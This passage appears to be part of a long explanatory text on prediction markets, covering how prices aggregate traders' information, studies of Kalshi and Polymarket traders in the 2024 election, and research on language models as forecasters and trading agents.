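The contract on two heads has a property called separability, which the matching contract lacks. A contract is separable if, whatever starting probabilities the traders share, their individual estimates can't all equal the same price while the contract's value is still uncertain. The matching contract isn't separable because fair coins leave both traders at 50%. The contract on two heads is separable because anyone who sees tails knows it is worthless, so the traders can't all agree on a price between zero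 and $1 while tails is still possible.

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that by the end of trading, the price of a separable contract approaches the value implied by all the traders' information combined. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no trader could gain by changing strategy alone. If a contract is not separable, there are starting beliefs and an equilibrium for which the price does not approach that value. The result applies to markets that use Hanson's scoring rules, among others.

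The theorem holds even if traders bluff. Ann could see tails, buy anyway to mislead Bill, and sell at a higher price later. But as long as the price of a separable contract differs from the pooled answer, at least one trader has information that implies a different value and can expect to profit by trading on it. The price therefore reaches the pooled answer by the end of trading, though bluffing can delay it until then.

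The matching contract fails only when both coins are exactly fair. If Bill's coin lands heads 60% of the time, Ann's estimate is 60% after she sees heads and 40% after she sees tails, so her trade reveals her flip. But if his coin lands heads 51% of the time, she moves the price by only one cent, and Bill could easily mistake that move for a random order.

A political contract can have the same structure. Suppose one trader knows which party will win the Senate, another knows which will win the House, and the contract pays if the same party wins both. If each trader thinks the other chamber is an even race, neither can profit from what they know. The exchange could fix this by listing a separate contract on the Senate. The Senate expert would push its price toward zero or $1, and the House expert could then combine that price with their own knowledge. Laboratory markets that Charles Plott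 and Shyam Sunder ran in the 1980s fit this reasoning. Galanis reports that those markets combined traders' private information when people could bet separately on every possible outcome, but failed to in some other designs.

Another remedy is to let traders get more information. With the matching contract at 50 cents, anyone who could see both coins would make 50 cents on each contract, so they would pay up to that much per contract to see them. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) let traders acquire extra signals in this way because they found that a separable contract can stop being separable after a small change in what traders know.

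Separable contracts can also fail to combine what traders know if the traders dislike betting when they are unsure of the odds. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed this, and found that the opening price, which an uninformed market maker chooses, can affect the final price. They confirmed both results in an experiment and defined a stricter version of separability that avoids the problem.

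All these theorems assume that traders can reason about what others know, and about what others think they know. Bill needed only one step of this reasoning to interpret Ann's purchase. According to Galanis, most people manage no more than two steps in experiments that require longer chains. Galanis later ran the same kind of market with AI traders.

Prices in laboratory markets leave out much of what traders know. In 2021 Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth analysed 664 experimental markets from five studies. According to Galanis's summary, prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information that traders held. The traders already had this private information, so the cost of acquiring it can't explain why prices left so much of it out.

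### Why anyone would trade

Ann and Bill traded with a market maker whose sponsor was willing to lose money. If they had to trade with each other, they might not trade at all.

Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and Ann has commissioned a private poll that puts the chance at either 70% or 30%, with both results equally likely beforehand. Bill has not seen the poll but knows that she has. If he offers to buy a Yes contract at 50 cents, she will sell only when the poll puts the chance at 30%, so he will pay 50 cents for something worth 30. If he offers to sell at 50 cents, she will buy only when the contract is worth 70. Bill is safe only if he pays 30 cents or less when buying and charges 70 cents or more when selling, and at those prices Ann has nothing to gain.

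In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this. Rational traders who start from the same probabilities, and have no reason to trade except private information, should refuse to bet with one another. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the bet can't be profitable for both sides when averaged over the cases in which both would accept it.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a second obstacle in 1980. If prices already contained all available information, nobody could make money by collecting it, so nobody would pay for polls or research, and prices couldn't contain what that research would have found. Prices therefore have to be wrong often enough for traders to earn back what they spend on research.

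Both problems become manageable when some people trade for other reasons. They may be insuring themselves, supporting their party, enjoying a bet, or acting on a tip that they wrongly believe is valuable. Economists call them noise traders, after work by Fischer Black in the 1980s. Black argued that markets need noise traders because two people with the same information have no reason to trade (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

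Suppose one in five of Bill's trades is with Ann or someone else who has seen the poll, and the other four are with fans who buy or sell at random. Bill can now bid 46 cents and ask 54. When someone who has seen the poll sells to him, he pays 46 cents for a contract worth 30 and loses 16. When a fan sells to him, the contract is worth 50 on average and he gains 4. Four gains of 4 cents cover one loss of 16, so he breaks even, and all of Ann's profit comes from the fans. The trades also carry information, since a sale makes it more likely that the poll was bad for the candidate and lowers the best estimate of the candidate's chance to 46%.

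As more people buy the poll, Bill has to quote wider prices and the poll becomes less valuable:

| Share of trades by people who have seen the poll | Bill's bid and asking price | Their profit per contract | Fans' loss per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 and 54 cents | 16 cents | 4 cents |
| 50% | 40 and 60 cents | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| 80% | 34 and 66 cents | 4 cents | 16 cents |
| 100% | 30 and 70 cents | 0 | (no fans) |

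If the poll costs the equivalent of 10 cents per contract, people keep buying it until half the trades come from those who have seen it. The first purchase of a contract then moves the estimate from 50% to 60%, halfway to the 70% that a good poll supports. The price reflects cheaper information more fully. The last row is the case Grossman and Stiglitz ruled out, because anyone who paid for the poll would lose what they paid.

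The number of fans matters too. If Ann pays $100 for the poll and makes 16 cents a contract, she has to trade 625 contracts to recover the cost, and at those odds the fans have to trade 2,500. In a market with only a few hundred dollars in it, she can't earn back the cost of a poll. The price may still be accurate if somebody has useful information for free.

A subsidy can take the fans' place, because under LMSR informed traders can profit at the sponsor's expense even if nobody else makes a mistake. Real traders may also start from different views of the world, in which case the no-trade theorem doesn't apply to them.

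By the same reasoning, someone who pushes a price away from the truth may end up making it more accurate, because anyone who corrects it stands to profit. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites evidence of this but warns that correction requires informed traders who are willing to trade. It also found that online markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, a subject on which few outsiders have information. In a field experiment that Galanis describes, researchers moved the prices of 817 prediction markets at random and could still detect the effect after 60 days.

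### The marginal trader

If noise traders lose money and informed traders make it, informed traders may influence the price far out of proportion to their number. The economist Robert Forsythe and colleagues proposed this in 1992 to explain why the Iowa market had forecast well even though its participants came from a single university and often bet on the candidate they liked. Under their marginal-trader hypothesis, the average participant is biased, but a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price.

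Suppose hundreds of fans will buy Yes contracts at almost any price, and one wealthy trader is confident that each contract is worth 43 cents. The trader offers contracts at 44 cents and offers more whenever those sell. The price stays near 44 cents until the trader's money runs out, however much the fans overvalue the contracts.

The trader has to commit a lot of money, though. Among Kelly bettors, a biased minority pulls the price toward its own view in proportion to its share of the money. If people with 7% of the money think the chance is 20% and the rest think it is 57%, the price is 54 cents. If the first group has 37% of the money, the price is 43 cents.

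### Kalshi's traders in 2024

In the autumn of 2024, prediction markets put Donald Trump's chance of winning the presidency 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the leading forecasts based on polls. Many critics blamed the traders, who were mostly young men. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) tested this criticism with anonymized records from Kalshi of every trade in its election markets between 4 October, when it first listed them, and election day.

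The critics were right about who was trading: 86% of the traders were male, half were under 30, and men accounted for 97% of the money traded. But Crane and Strumpf found that the traders' politics leaned against Trump, even though the prices favoured him throughout. Weighted by trading volume, the zip codes where they lived had voted only 28% Republican.

A small number of accounts did most of the trading:

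| Trades placed | Share of users | Share of volume | Return after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The people who traded once lost 56% of their money, mainly because they had put 73% of it on Kamala Harris. Crane and Strumpf think some did so to express support and others because the less likely candidate paid more. The heaviest traders put 64% of their money on Trump. Crane and Strumpf attribute about half of the differences in return between the groups to which candidate people backed, and the returns in the table would be very different if Harris had won. People may also have stopped after a first loss, which would leave more losers among the single-trade users.

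The heaviest traders are better judged by the prices they paid, because most of their money belonged to accounts that bet on both sides. They bought contracts on the two main candidates at an average of 51.8 cents and won 50.8% of the time, so the prices they paid were about right. Single-trade users paid 43.8 cents on average and won 27.5% of the time.

### Did traders bet on their politics?

Crane and Strumpf used the vote in each trader's zip code to estimate the trader's party, because they did not know how any individual had voted. Someone who lived where Trump won 80–20 counted as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. Using these weights, they compared the share of their money that Republicans and Democrats had bet on Republican candidates.

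Among people who traded once, the share of money placed on Republicans was 6.8 percentage points higher for Republican traders than for Democratic ones. The gap was 6.9 points for people with 2 to 10 trades, 4.5 points for those with 11 to 100, and −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero, for those with more than 100. A regression that controlled for age and sex gave the same pattern. Among casual traders, an extra 10 points of Republican vote in the zip code went with about 5 more points of money on Republicans, compared with 0.8 points among heavy traders.

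Part of this result is mechanical, because a market maker who buys Yes from one person and No from another ends up on both sides, whatever their own politics. Crane and Strumpf checked for this by separating heavy traders who held substantial positions on both sides from those who mostly backed one. The first group accounted for about four-fifths of the heavy traders' volume and showed no partisan gap. Among the others, Republicans still put 4.8 points more of their money on Republicans. Heavy traders who picked a side were therefore still partisan, though less so than casual traders, and much of the heavy traders' money wasn't backing either candidate.

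The volume shares also understate how much casual traders mattered. Accounts with 100 or fewer trades made about 7% of Kalshi's total election volume, which includes sales. But in Crane and Strumpf's breakdown of purchases by party, the same accounts made about 37% of the purchases, and 45% of those on the two main presidential contracts. Active traders resell more of what they buy, but that effect seems too small to explain the difference. The conclusion about partisanship still holds, because the gap across all traders, weighted by the money they spent on purchases, was only 0.6 points. The claim that a tiny minority set the price is harder to defend if casual traders supplied over a third of the new money.

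### Brier scores and the House districts

Crane and Strumpf scored each forecaster every day and averaged the scores. A lower score is better. The table leaves out the bookmakers and the Betfair exchange, whose national scores were close to Kalshi's.

| Forecaster | National race | Seven battleground states | Nineteen Senate races | House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
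| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 of 24) |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | | | |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | | | |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | |

The last three rows are forecasts based on polls. In the national race, every market beat every one of them.

But that comparison rests on a single election. A forecaster who gave Trump 57% every day scored 0.185, and one who gave him 50% scored 0.25. If Harris had won, the 57% forecast would have scored 0.325 and the ranking would have reversed. The battleground states add little independent evidence, because Trump won all seven and their results tend to move together. The Senate races are a better test, and Kalshi beat FiveThirtyEight by only 0.004 on those.

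In the House of Representatives races, Kalshi's market did worse than FiveThirtyEight's model, which had the better score in 20 of 24 districts. Kalshi opened contracts on those districts six days before the election, and they drew $236,000 in total, an average of less than $10,000 each. Kalshi's score of 0.241 was barely better than answering 50% every time. A trader who had bought one contract a day on whichever side FiveThirtyEight favoured would have made 58 cents for every dollar staked, before fees. The same method would have lost 92 cents per dollar in the national race.

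We would expect this from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, since a market with $10,000 in it can't repay much research. Crane and Strumpf give a similar explanation but accept that the sample is too small to rule out a bad week. FiveThirtyEight published its forecasts for free, so a trader could correct the prices without paying for research, but there had to be enough money on the other side of the trade to make the effort worthwhile.

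PredictIt provides another test of whether the amount of money behind a view affects the price more than the number of traders who hold it. It limited each trader to $850 per contract, so no one could dominate a market. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their contracts on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%, a much wider gap than Kalshi's. In 2024, its prices gave Trump a 53% chance of winning on average, between the polls' 50–51% and the other markets' 57–60%. Both results are what the marginal-trader hypothesis implies. However, PredictIt also differed from Kalshi in its fees and users, and the party comparison covers only 239 people.

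It is also uncertain how much of Kalshi's accuracy came from its own traders. In *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine betting platforms during the same election. They used a method from stock-market research that estimates how much of the movement in a shared underlying price begins on each exchange, and attributed nearly 85% of it to Polymarket and Betfair together. Kalshi's traders could have kept its price accurate by copying those prices, even if they had little information of their own. Crane and Strumpf note that one person with several Polymarket accounts had reportedly bet more than $30 million on Trump there.

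### The 3% on Polymarket

Crane and Strumpf sorted traders by how often they traded. Roberto Gomez-Cram and three co-authors at London Business School and Yale sorted them by skill, which is closer to what the marginal-trader hypothesis is about. Their April 2026 working paper covers 1.7 million Polymarket accounts and $13.7 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts make money persistently and generate most of the price discovery, meaning the movement of prices toward the right answer.

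Because a high profit can come from one lucky bet, the researchers compared each account's record with 10,000 simulations in which it chose sides at random. If an account bought twenty 50-cent contracts and won 15, the record suggests skill, because someone tossing a coin would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. But half of all coin-tossers would win a single million-dollar bet at 50 cents, so an account's profit from one such bet doesn't show skill. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random benchmark.

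In *Wisdom of a Few?*, LeCompte reports that the resulting group of skilled traders made up 3.1% of accounts, and market makers another 0.1%. Press reports give different percentages because the figure in MEXC's *Polymarket Accuracy Driven by 3.14% of Traders, Study Finds* covers only skilled traders, while The Jerusalem Post's "less than 3.5%" covers both groups. The two groups together took over 30% of the profits. Another 67% of accounts lost money, with records showing either bad luck or no skill.

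With so many accounts, some will pass any test of skill by luck. A 1% cutoff lets through one unskilled account in a hundred, so the researchers also checked whether skill lasted. Of the accounts that looked skilled in one set of events, 44% still looked skilled in a separate set, compared with about 10% in a similar test of mutual funds. About 60% of the winners the test had classed as lucky lost money in the second set. Akey and colleagues found weaker evidence of skill on the same exchange, where monthly performance persisted only modestly, but they tracked the profits of accounts that hadn't first been screened for luck.

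The skilled accounts' trades predicted both the next price change and the final outcome, and prices were closer to the outcome when those accounts did more of the trading. Some of this follows from the method, which classifies accounts as skilled if they buy contracts that later pay out. The results from the separate set of events are therefore more convincing.

These traders appear to trade mostly on public information. According to the abstract reproduced in IAQF's *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), a seminar notice from a quantitative-finance association, the skilled accounts react to news as it arrives, remove contradictions between the prices of related contracts, and bet against the crowd's habitual mistakes. They do this across many subjects, which people trading on secrets usually can't.

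An older study, *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022), reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It points out that if prices were accurate because individual errors cancelled out, they should improve as more people trade. Peter Bossaerts and his co-authors instead identified informed traders by how they traded. Galanis reports that these traders were a small minority, and that markets with them forecast better than markets without them.

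Other Polymarket records show that trading a lot is a poor sign of skill. Pew Research Center found that among the 11% of users who made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, the typical one lost about $140. Kalshi's heaviest traders profited as a group, but a few large winners can produce that result even when most members lose. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) found that 1% of Polymarket's wallets accounted for 79.2% of trading. Large backers of Trump and large backers of Harris later traded more similar mixes of subjects than the two candidates' small backers did, which may mean that politics shaped the large backers' choices less. But the difference was not statistically reliable when the researchers weighted subjects by the money spent on them.

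### What the other traders contribute

The phrase "wisdom of crowds" suggests that everyone contributes a little information and the errors cancel out. *Prediction Laundering* (2026) argues that Polymarket's price may instead reflect the strategic moves of a few dominant traders, and so shouldn't be presented as a neutral consensus. Gomez-Cram and colleagues' results support the objection to the word "consensus", but they don't show that the price is less accurate as a result, since the skilled minority moved prices toward the outcome. That minority was 3.1% of 1.7 million accounts, or more than 50,000.

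The remaining traders may add little information, but the skilled ones couldn't make money without them. In the example with the private poll, each of Ann's 16 cents came from a fan, and with no fans she would not have bought the poll. Gomez-Cram and Advisor Perspectives both say that on Polymarket the majority's losses fund the minority that makes the prices accurate. Retail traders paid poor prices in Della Vedova's study, excerpted by Quantpedia, so part of the skilled traders' profit probably comes from good timing rather than research.

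The arrangement can last only if the losses continue. Advisor Perspectives expects a steady supply of people who believe in their own forecasts. If fewer of them traded, the least profitable research would stop first, probably in small markets such as Kalshi's markets on House districts, where a free statistical model was already more accurate than the price.

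## AI systems as traders and as forecasting tools

Anyone could have read FiveThirtyEight's free forecasts for the House districts and traded on them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now search the news and give a probability for almost any listed question. Traders can use them in three ways. A person can ask a model for a forecast, weigh it against other evidence and place the order. A program can apply a fixed betting rule to the model's forecast, as Gu and colleagues' $200 agent did on Kalshi. Or an AI agent can make every decision, including which contracts to look at, how much to stake and when to sell.

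In each case, the exchange receives an order with a price and a quantity. Brokers have begun to make it easy for customers to connect their own AI agents to their accounts. Galanis notes that Robinhood announced this option in May 2026.

Models have improved quickly, so each result below describes only the models that researchers tested, at the date given.

### Does an AI forecast add anything to the price?

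*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system that the investment firm Bridgewater built. Ten runs of a language model search the news independently, and each produces a probability. A supervising model then searches for facts that would settle disagreements among the runs, and replaces their average only if its confidence in the correction is high. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so the system finally multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%.

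Alur and colleagues first tested the system on ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with people on questions from forecasting sites and data series. On 498 questions from 2024, the system's Brier score was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 0.145 for members of the public. The system's lead over the superforecasters was too small to distinguish from luck. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different system, the Belief-Logit-Forecaster, led the benchmark by July 2026.

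A second test used 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that settled in April and May 2025. The team asked for a forecast at five dates in the life of each market, which made 1,610 questions:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.111 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 0.132 |
| Two-thirds market price, one-third AIA Forecaster | 0.106 |

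The system was less accurate than the price, but mixing the two beat the price alone. The arithmetic of the Brier score explains how. If a mixture gives weight *w* to the model and 1 − *w* to the market, then

mixture's score = *w* × model's score + (1 − *w*) × market's score − *w*(1 − *w*) × *D*

where *D* is the average squared gap between the model's forecast and the price. The weighted average of the two scores is 0.116, so disagreement must have removed about 0.010. That implies a *D* of about 0.043, or a typical gap of 21 percentage points.

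Some mixture of the model's forecast and the price beats the price alone only if events happen more often than the price implies when the model is above it, and less often when the model is below it. A random number generator also disagrees with the price, but its disagreements don't meet this condition. A trader who follows the model profits under the same condition. Someone who bought one contract on the model's side for every percentage point of disagreement would have made about $1.40 per question before trading costs, even though the model's forecasts were worse than the price. This is the divergence term in Gu and colleagues' theorem.

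The model's forecasts therefore contained something that was missing from the price. It may have been news that traders had overlooked or had no reason to look for. The test included any market with at least 5,000 contracts traded, which can amount to only a few thousand dollars, and traders can't earn enough in small markets to justify much research. The model may also have corrected a recurring error in the prices without any new information about the events.

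Another possible explanation is that some searches returned articles written after the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. On ForecastBench, replacing every heavily suspect forecast with 50% worsened the score by less than 0.001, but they did not report the same check for the 322 markets. In a live test in August 2025, where leaks were impossible, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but only 64 markets had closed by then, too few to rule out luck.

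The one-third weight is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 47%. The interval may be too narrow because questions about the same market share an outcome.

Later models did better in Gu and colleagues' 2026 study, which included versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. Five of the 18 forecasters beat the market price without any mixing. Neither study tested the newest models, released in autumn 2026, against market prices.

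### A good score and a losing account

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that compares forecast scores with trading returns. Its first results covered 1,367 events that had settled by 11 October 2025. Every model received the same summary of recent news and the current market prices, then stated a probability for each contract.

Yang and colleagues call the models' market returns "promising", but Wang and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the leading models matched the market's forecast quality without breaking even. A model that has seen the market price can match the market's score by repeating that price, but it then has no edge, and any bets it makes lose the spread and the fees. Yang and colleagues also found that the models took in new information more slowly than the market as settlement approached, so a late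 disagreement with the price often meant that the model's forecast was out of date.

Training a model to pick outcomes more accurately doesn't necessarily improve its trading returns. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which training made an agent more accurate but worsened its returns, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%. A model can improve this kind of accuracy by always choosing the favourite, regardless of price.

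In Wang and colleagues' own system, Raven-Agent, a language model estimates the probability, and ordinary code decides whether to trade and how much to stake. The code ranks possible trades by expected return per dollar, adjusted for how long the money would be tied up. It rejects trades with stale prices, little liquidity or too much money already on the same event, and it stakes at most a quarter of the Kelly amount.

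To test the betting rules alone, they replayed one set of archived Polymarket forecasts from 2026 under five rules:

| Betting rule | Trades | Total staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| The same trades, with stakes in proportion to the edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 when the edge exceeds 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that pass Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
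| Trades that pass the checks, with Raven-Agent's stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329 on settled contracts, worse than always answering 50%. Those that differed most from the market price were often the most wrong, so staking in proportion to the difference led to heavy losses. That staking rule is close to the Brier rule of Gu and colleagues, which guarantees an expected profit only to someone whose forecasts are more accurate than the price.

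One archived trade shows how a large edge can arise. In March 2026 the market price implied a 65% chance that crude oil would settle at $100 or more by the end of the month. The agent started from that figure and subtracted 20 points because the contract depended on official settlement prices, 17 because a note on the market page mentioned oil only above $70, and 10 because little time remained, which left 18%. Full Kelly betting would have put 72% of the bankroll on No. But other traders could read the same rules and calendar, so the price probably already reflected most of those adjustments.

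The sample is too small to recommend Raven-Agent's rule. It made $131 on 42 trades, with unsettled trades valued at the latest market price. Wang and colleagues calculated the 95% interval for the return, 3.8% to 30%, as if the trades were independent, though the archive contained related bets. On 132 trades with flat $10 stakes, Raven-Agent's selections returned 5.9%, with an interval that included zero. There is stronger evidence that the betting rule can matter, because every rule used the same forecasts and the interval for the worst one, a loss of 29% to 72%, doesn't overlap with Raven-Agent's.

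### Agents that make every decision

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let six models trade with real money from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each model started with $10,000 on Kalshi and made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade in 29 series of markets, but each couldn't put more than 15% of its account into one market. From 9 February they also traded on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for contracts.

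| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Settled Kalshi bets won | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.8% | 155 |
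| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0 |

All six lost money on Kalshi over the 57 days. On Polymarket the average loss was 1.1%, including the model that never traded.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the design of the platform strongly affects which models succeed. But the models made 481 trades on Polymarket and 2,916 on Kalshi, and an account that holds mostly cash can't lose much. The paper also reports an average Kalshi return of −22.6% over the four weeks of the Polymarket trial, but its tables show the average Kalshi account falling from about $8,620 on 14 February to $7,605 on 9 March, a loss of 12%.

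The Kalshi result mostly reflects bets on weather, such as temperature and snowfall, which made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets. Traders in those markets may use specialist weather models, whereas the agents had a general web search.

Trading costs must also explain part of the losses. The agents could place only orders that filled immediately, so they always paid the spread and the taker fee. They closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement and paid both again on those trades. Zhang and colleagues put typical spreads at 2 to 5 cents. At those spreads, buying a 50-cent Kalshi contract and selling it at an unchanged price would cost 5.5 to 8.5 cents including fees, or 11% to 17% of the stake. The experiment had no randomly choosing trader for comparison, so it can't separate losses caused by these costs from losses caused by bad forecasts.

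A much smaller test did include a random trader. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and already dated model, lost 2.8% of its money, while the random trader lost 0.1%. But the random trader bought far fewer contracts, and it lost about 6 cents per contract, compared with about 5 cents for the model. A simple rule that bought after unusual price falls and sold after unusual rises made 1.7%, nearly all of it on one Bitcoin event.

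Win rates were again a poor guide to profit. On Polymarket, the test version of Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets, but its account lost 1.9%, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% of its bets and almost broke even. Grok's results also showed the danger of holding related bets. Its Kalshi account was up 15.5% on 6 February, but on 11 February it fell 9% in about five hours when several similar positions settled against it.

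Four newer models joined for three days in March with simulated money. Their returns ranged from −10% to +6%, but three days is too short a period to tell much about the models. The experiment therefore shows how general-purpose models of late 2025 and early 2026 traded on their own. Gu and colleagues' agent made money a few weeks later, using a Gemini 3 model but setting its stakes by formula.

### Three AI traders with different clues

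Galanis tested a different skill, inferring other traders' information from their trades. In each of his markets, three AI traders with £1,000 each took turns trading with an LMSR market maker. A contract paid out if an invented company met a profit target, and whether it did depended on three Yes/No facts about its sales. Each trader knew some of the facts, and together they knew them all. Because the contracts were separable, Ostrovsky's theorem implies that fully rational traders would have brought the price to the right answer at every level of difficulty.

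| Level | The contract pays if | The actual facts | Each trader knows | Median probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two facts are Yes | All Yes | One fact | Nearly 1 |
| Medium | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | One fact | Nearly 1 |
| Hard | All three are Yes | All Yes | One fact | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are Yes | All Yes | Two facts | 0.50 |

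These medians come from 1,772 markets in January 2026. The traders were eight mostly small or inexpensive models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

At the medium level, the last trader to act sees the No and can push the price to zero without interpreting anyone else's trades. At the hard level, the traders have to interpret each other's trades. The first sees a Yes but doesn't know the other two facts, so the contract has a one-in-four chance of paying, and the trader moves the price to 25 cents. The second also sees a Yes and infers that the first must have seen one too, or the price would be zero. The chance is now one in two, so the second trader moves the price to 50 cents. The third sees a Yes, infers that both earlier traders did too, and buys until the price is near $1.

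At the very hard level, each trader sees the other two traders' facts but not their own. The first trader sees two Yeses. The contract pays only if the missing fact is No, so the first trader sets the price at 50 cents. The others can infer from this price that the second and third facts aren't both No, since the first trader would then have set it at zero.

The second trader sees that the first and third facts are Yes and also thinks the chance is 50%, so the price doesn't move. If the third fact had been No, the second trader could have deduced that the second fact was Yes and would have known the contract's value for certain. The third trader can therefore conclude from the unchanged price that the third fact is Yes. Since all three facts are Yes, the contract is worthless, and the third trader should sell until the price is near zero.

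This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. The models could describe the puzzle when asked about it separately, but Galanis found no sign in their trading notes that they recognised it.

Letting the traders post public comments, telling them to plan ahead and giving them more rounds had no detectable effect on accuracy. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the traders what had and hadn't worked before, which also had no detectable effect.

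In April 2026 he ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table gives the share of markets whose final price came within 10 cents of the right answer, compared with the four most capable teams from January:

| Level | Best January teams | April models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

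Even at the easy level, where the median market was almost exactly right, a third of the best January teams' markets missed.

At the hardest level, the April models made different mistakes from January's weaker models. Among all the January teams, 30.3% of markets ended within 10 cents of the wrong answer, and 37.6% ended near 50 cents, where the price gives an observer no information about which answer is right. With the April models, 10.4% ended within 10 cents of the wrong answer and 66.0% ended near 50 cents. Fewer prices were badly misleading, but no more were right.

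Each level used only one combination of facts, which makes success harder to interpret. The weakest January models drifted toward 75 cents at both the hard and very hard levels. That looked fairly good at one level and bad at the other, though the traders may have understood neither. On a real exchange, traders also get most of their information from news rather than from one another's trades, so a model that fails this test may still forecast well.

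### Many traders, few models

If thousands of people trade on forecasts from the same few models, their mistakes may no longer cancel out. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes LMSR markets in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, bet on the answers to two-choice quiz questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70.

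Suppose *N* forecasters make errors of the same average size, and every pair of them has an error correlation of *ρ*. Averaging their forecasts then reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

With ten copies and a correlation of 0.70, the result is 1.4. Adding more copies cannot raise it above 1/*ρ*, which is also about 1.4. The ten-copy market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy did, and markets with 40 copies did no better.

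Mixing models helped somewhat. Across four small models from different developers, the correlation between errors was 0.40, so ten such forecasters are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference training, in which a model learns to favour the kinds of answers that raters preferred. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so part of the increase in similarity came as the copies improved. Some quiz questions are also harder for everyone, so even people who had never met would make correlated errors on them.

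Alur and colleagues' results suggest the same for real forecasts. On ForecastBench, averaging ten runs of their system improved its Brier score only from 0.118 to 0.114. Those figures imply that individual runs typically differed from their average by 6 or 7 percentage points. Nearly all of the remaining error was common to every run, though much of it came from events that nobody could have predicted.

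But the same study is evidence that AI traders can do more than add to the market's existing mistakes. On the 322 markets, the system's errors differed enough from the market's that a mixture of the two forecasts beat both. A shared model's effect on the price depends on how much of the money follows it. Among Kelly bettors, a thousand copies with $10 each affect the price as much as one trader with $10,000 and the same forecast. When the shared forecast is wrong, its users lose together, and anyone who bet against them profits.

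A market can also combine traders who make different errors by including both people and programs. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, ran such markets in April 2023 on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The human traders were researchers in the relevant fields, and the programs were simple traders trained on 402 earlier replications, not language models.

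For 15 of the studies, Chakravorti and colleagues ran a market of each kind. The final prices give Brier scores of 0.244 for people alone, 0.258 for people and programs together, and 0.262 for programs alone. None is much different from 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and with 15 studies the order could easily be due to chance. The programs contributed little, since on their own they priced all 30 findings between 61 and 76 cents, although only 17 held up. Adding people lowered the average price error in four of the six fields and raised it in marketing and education.

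### Forecasting tools that read the price

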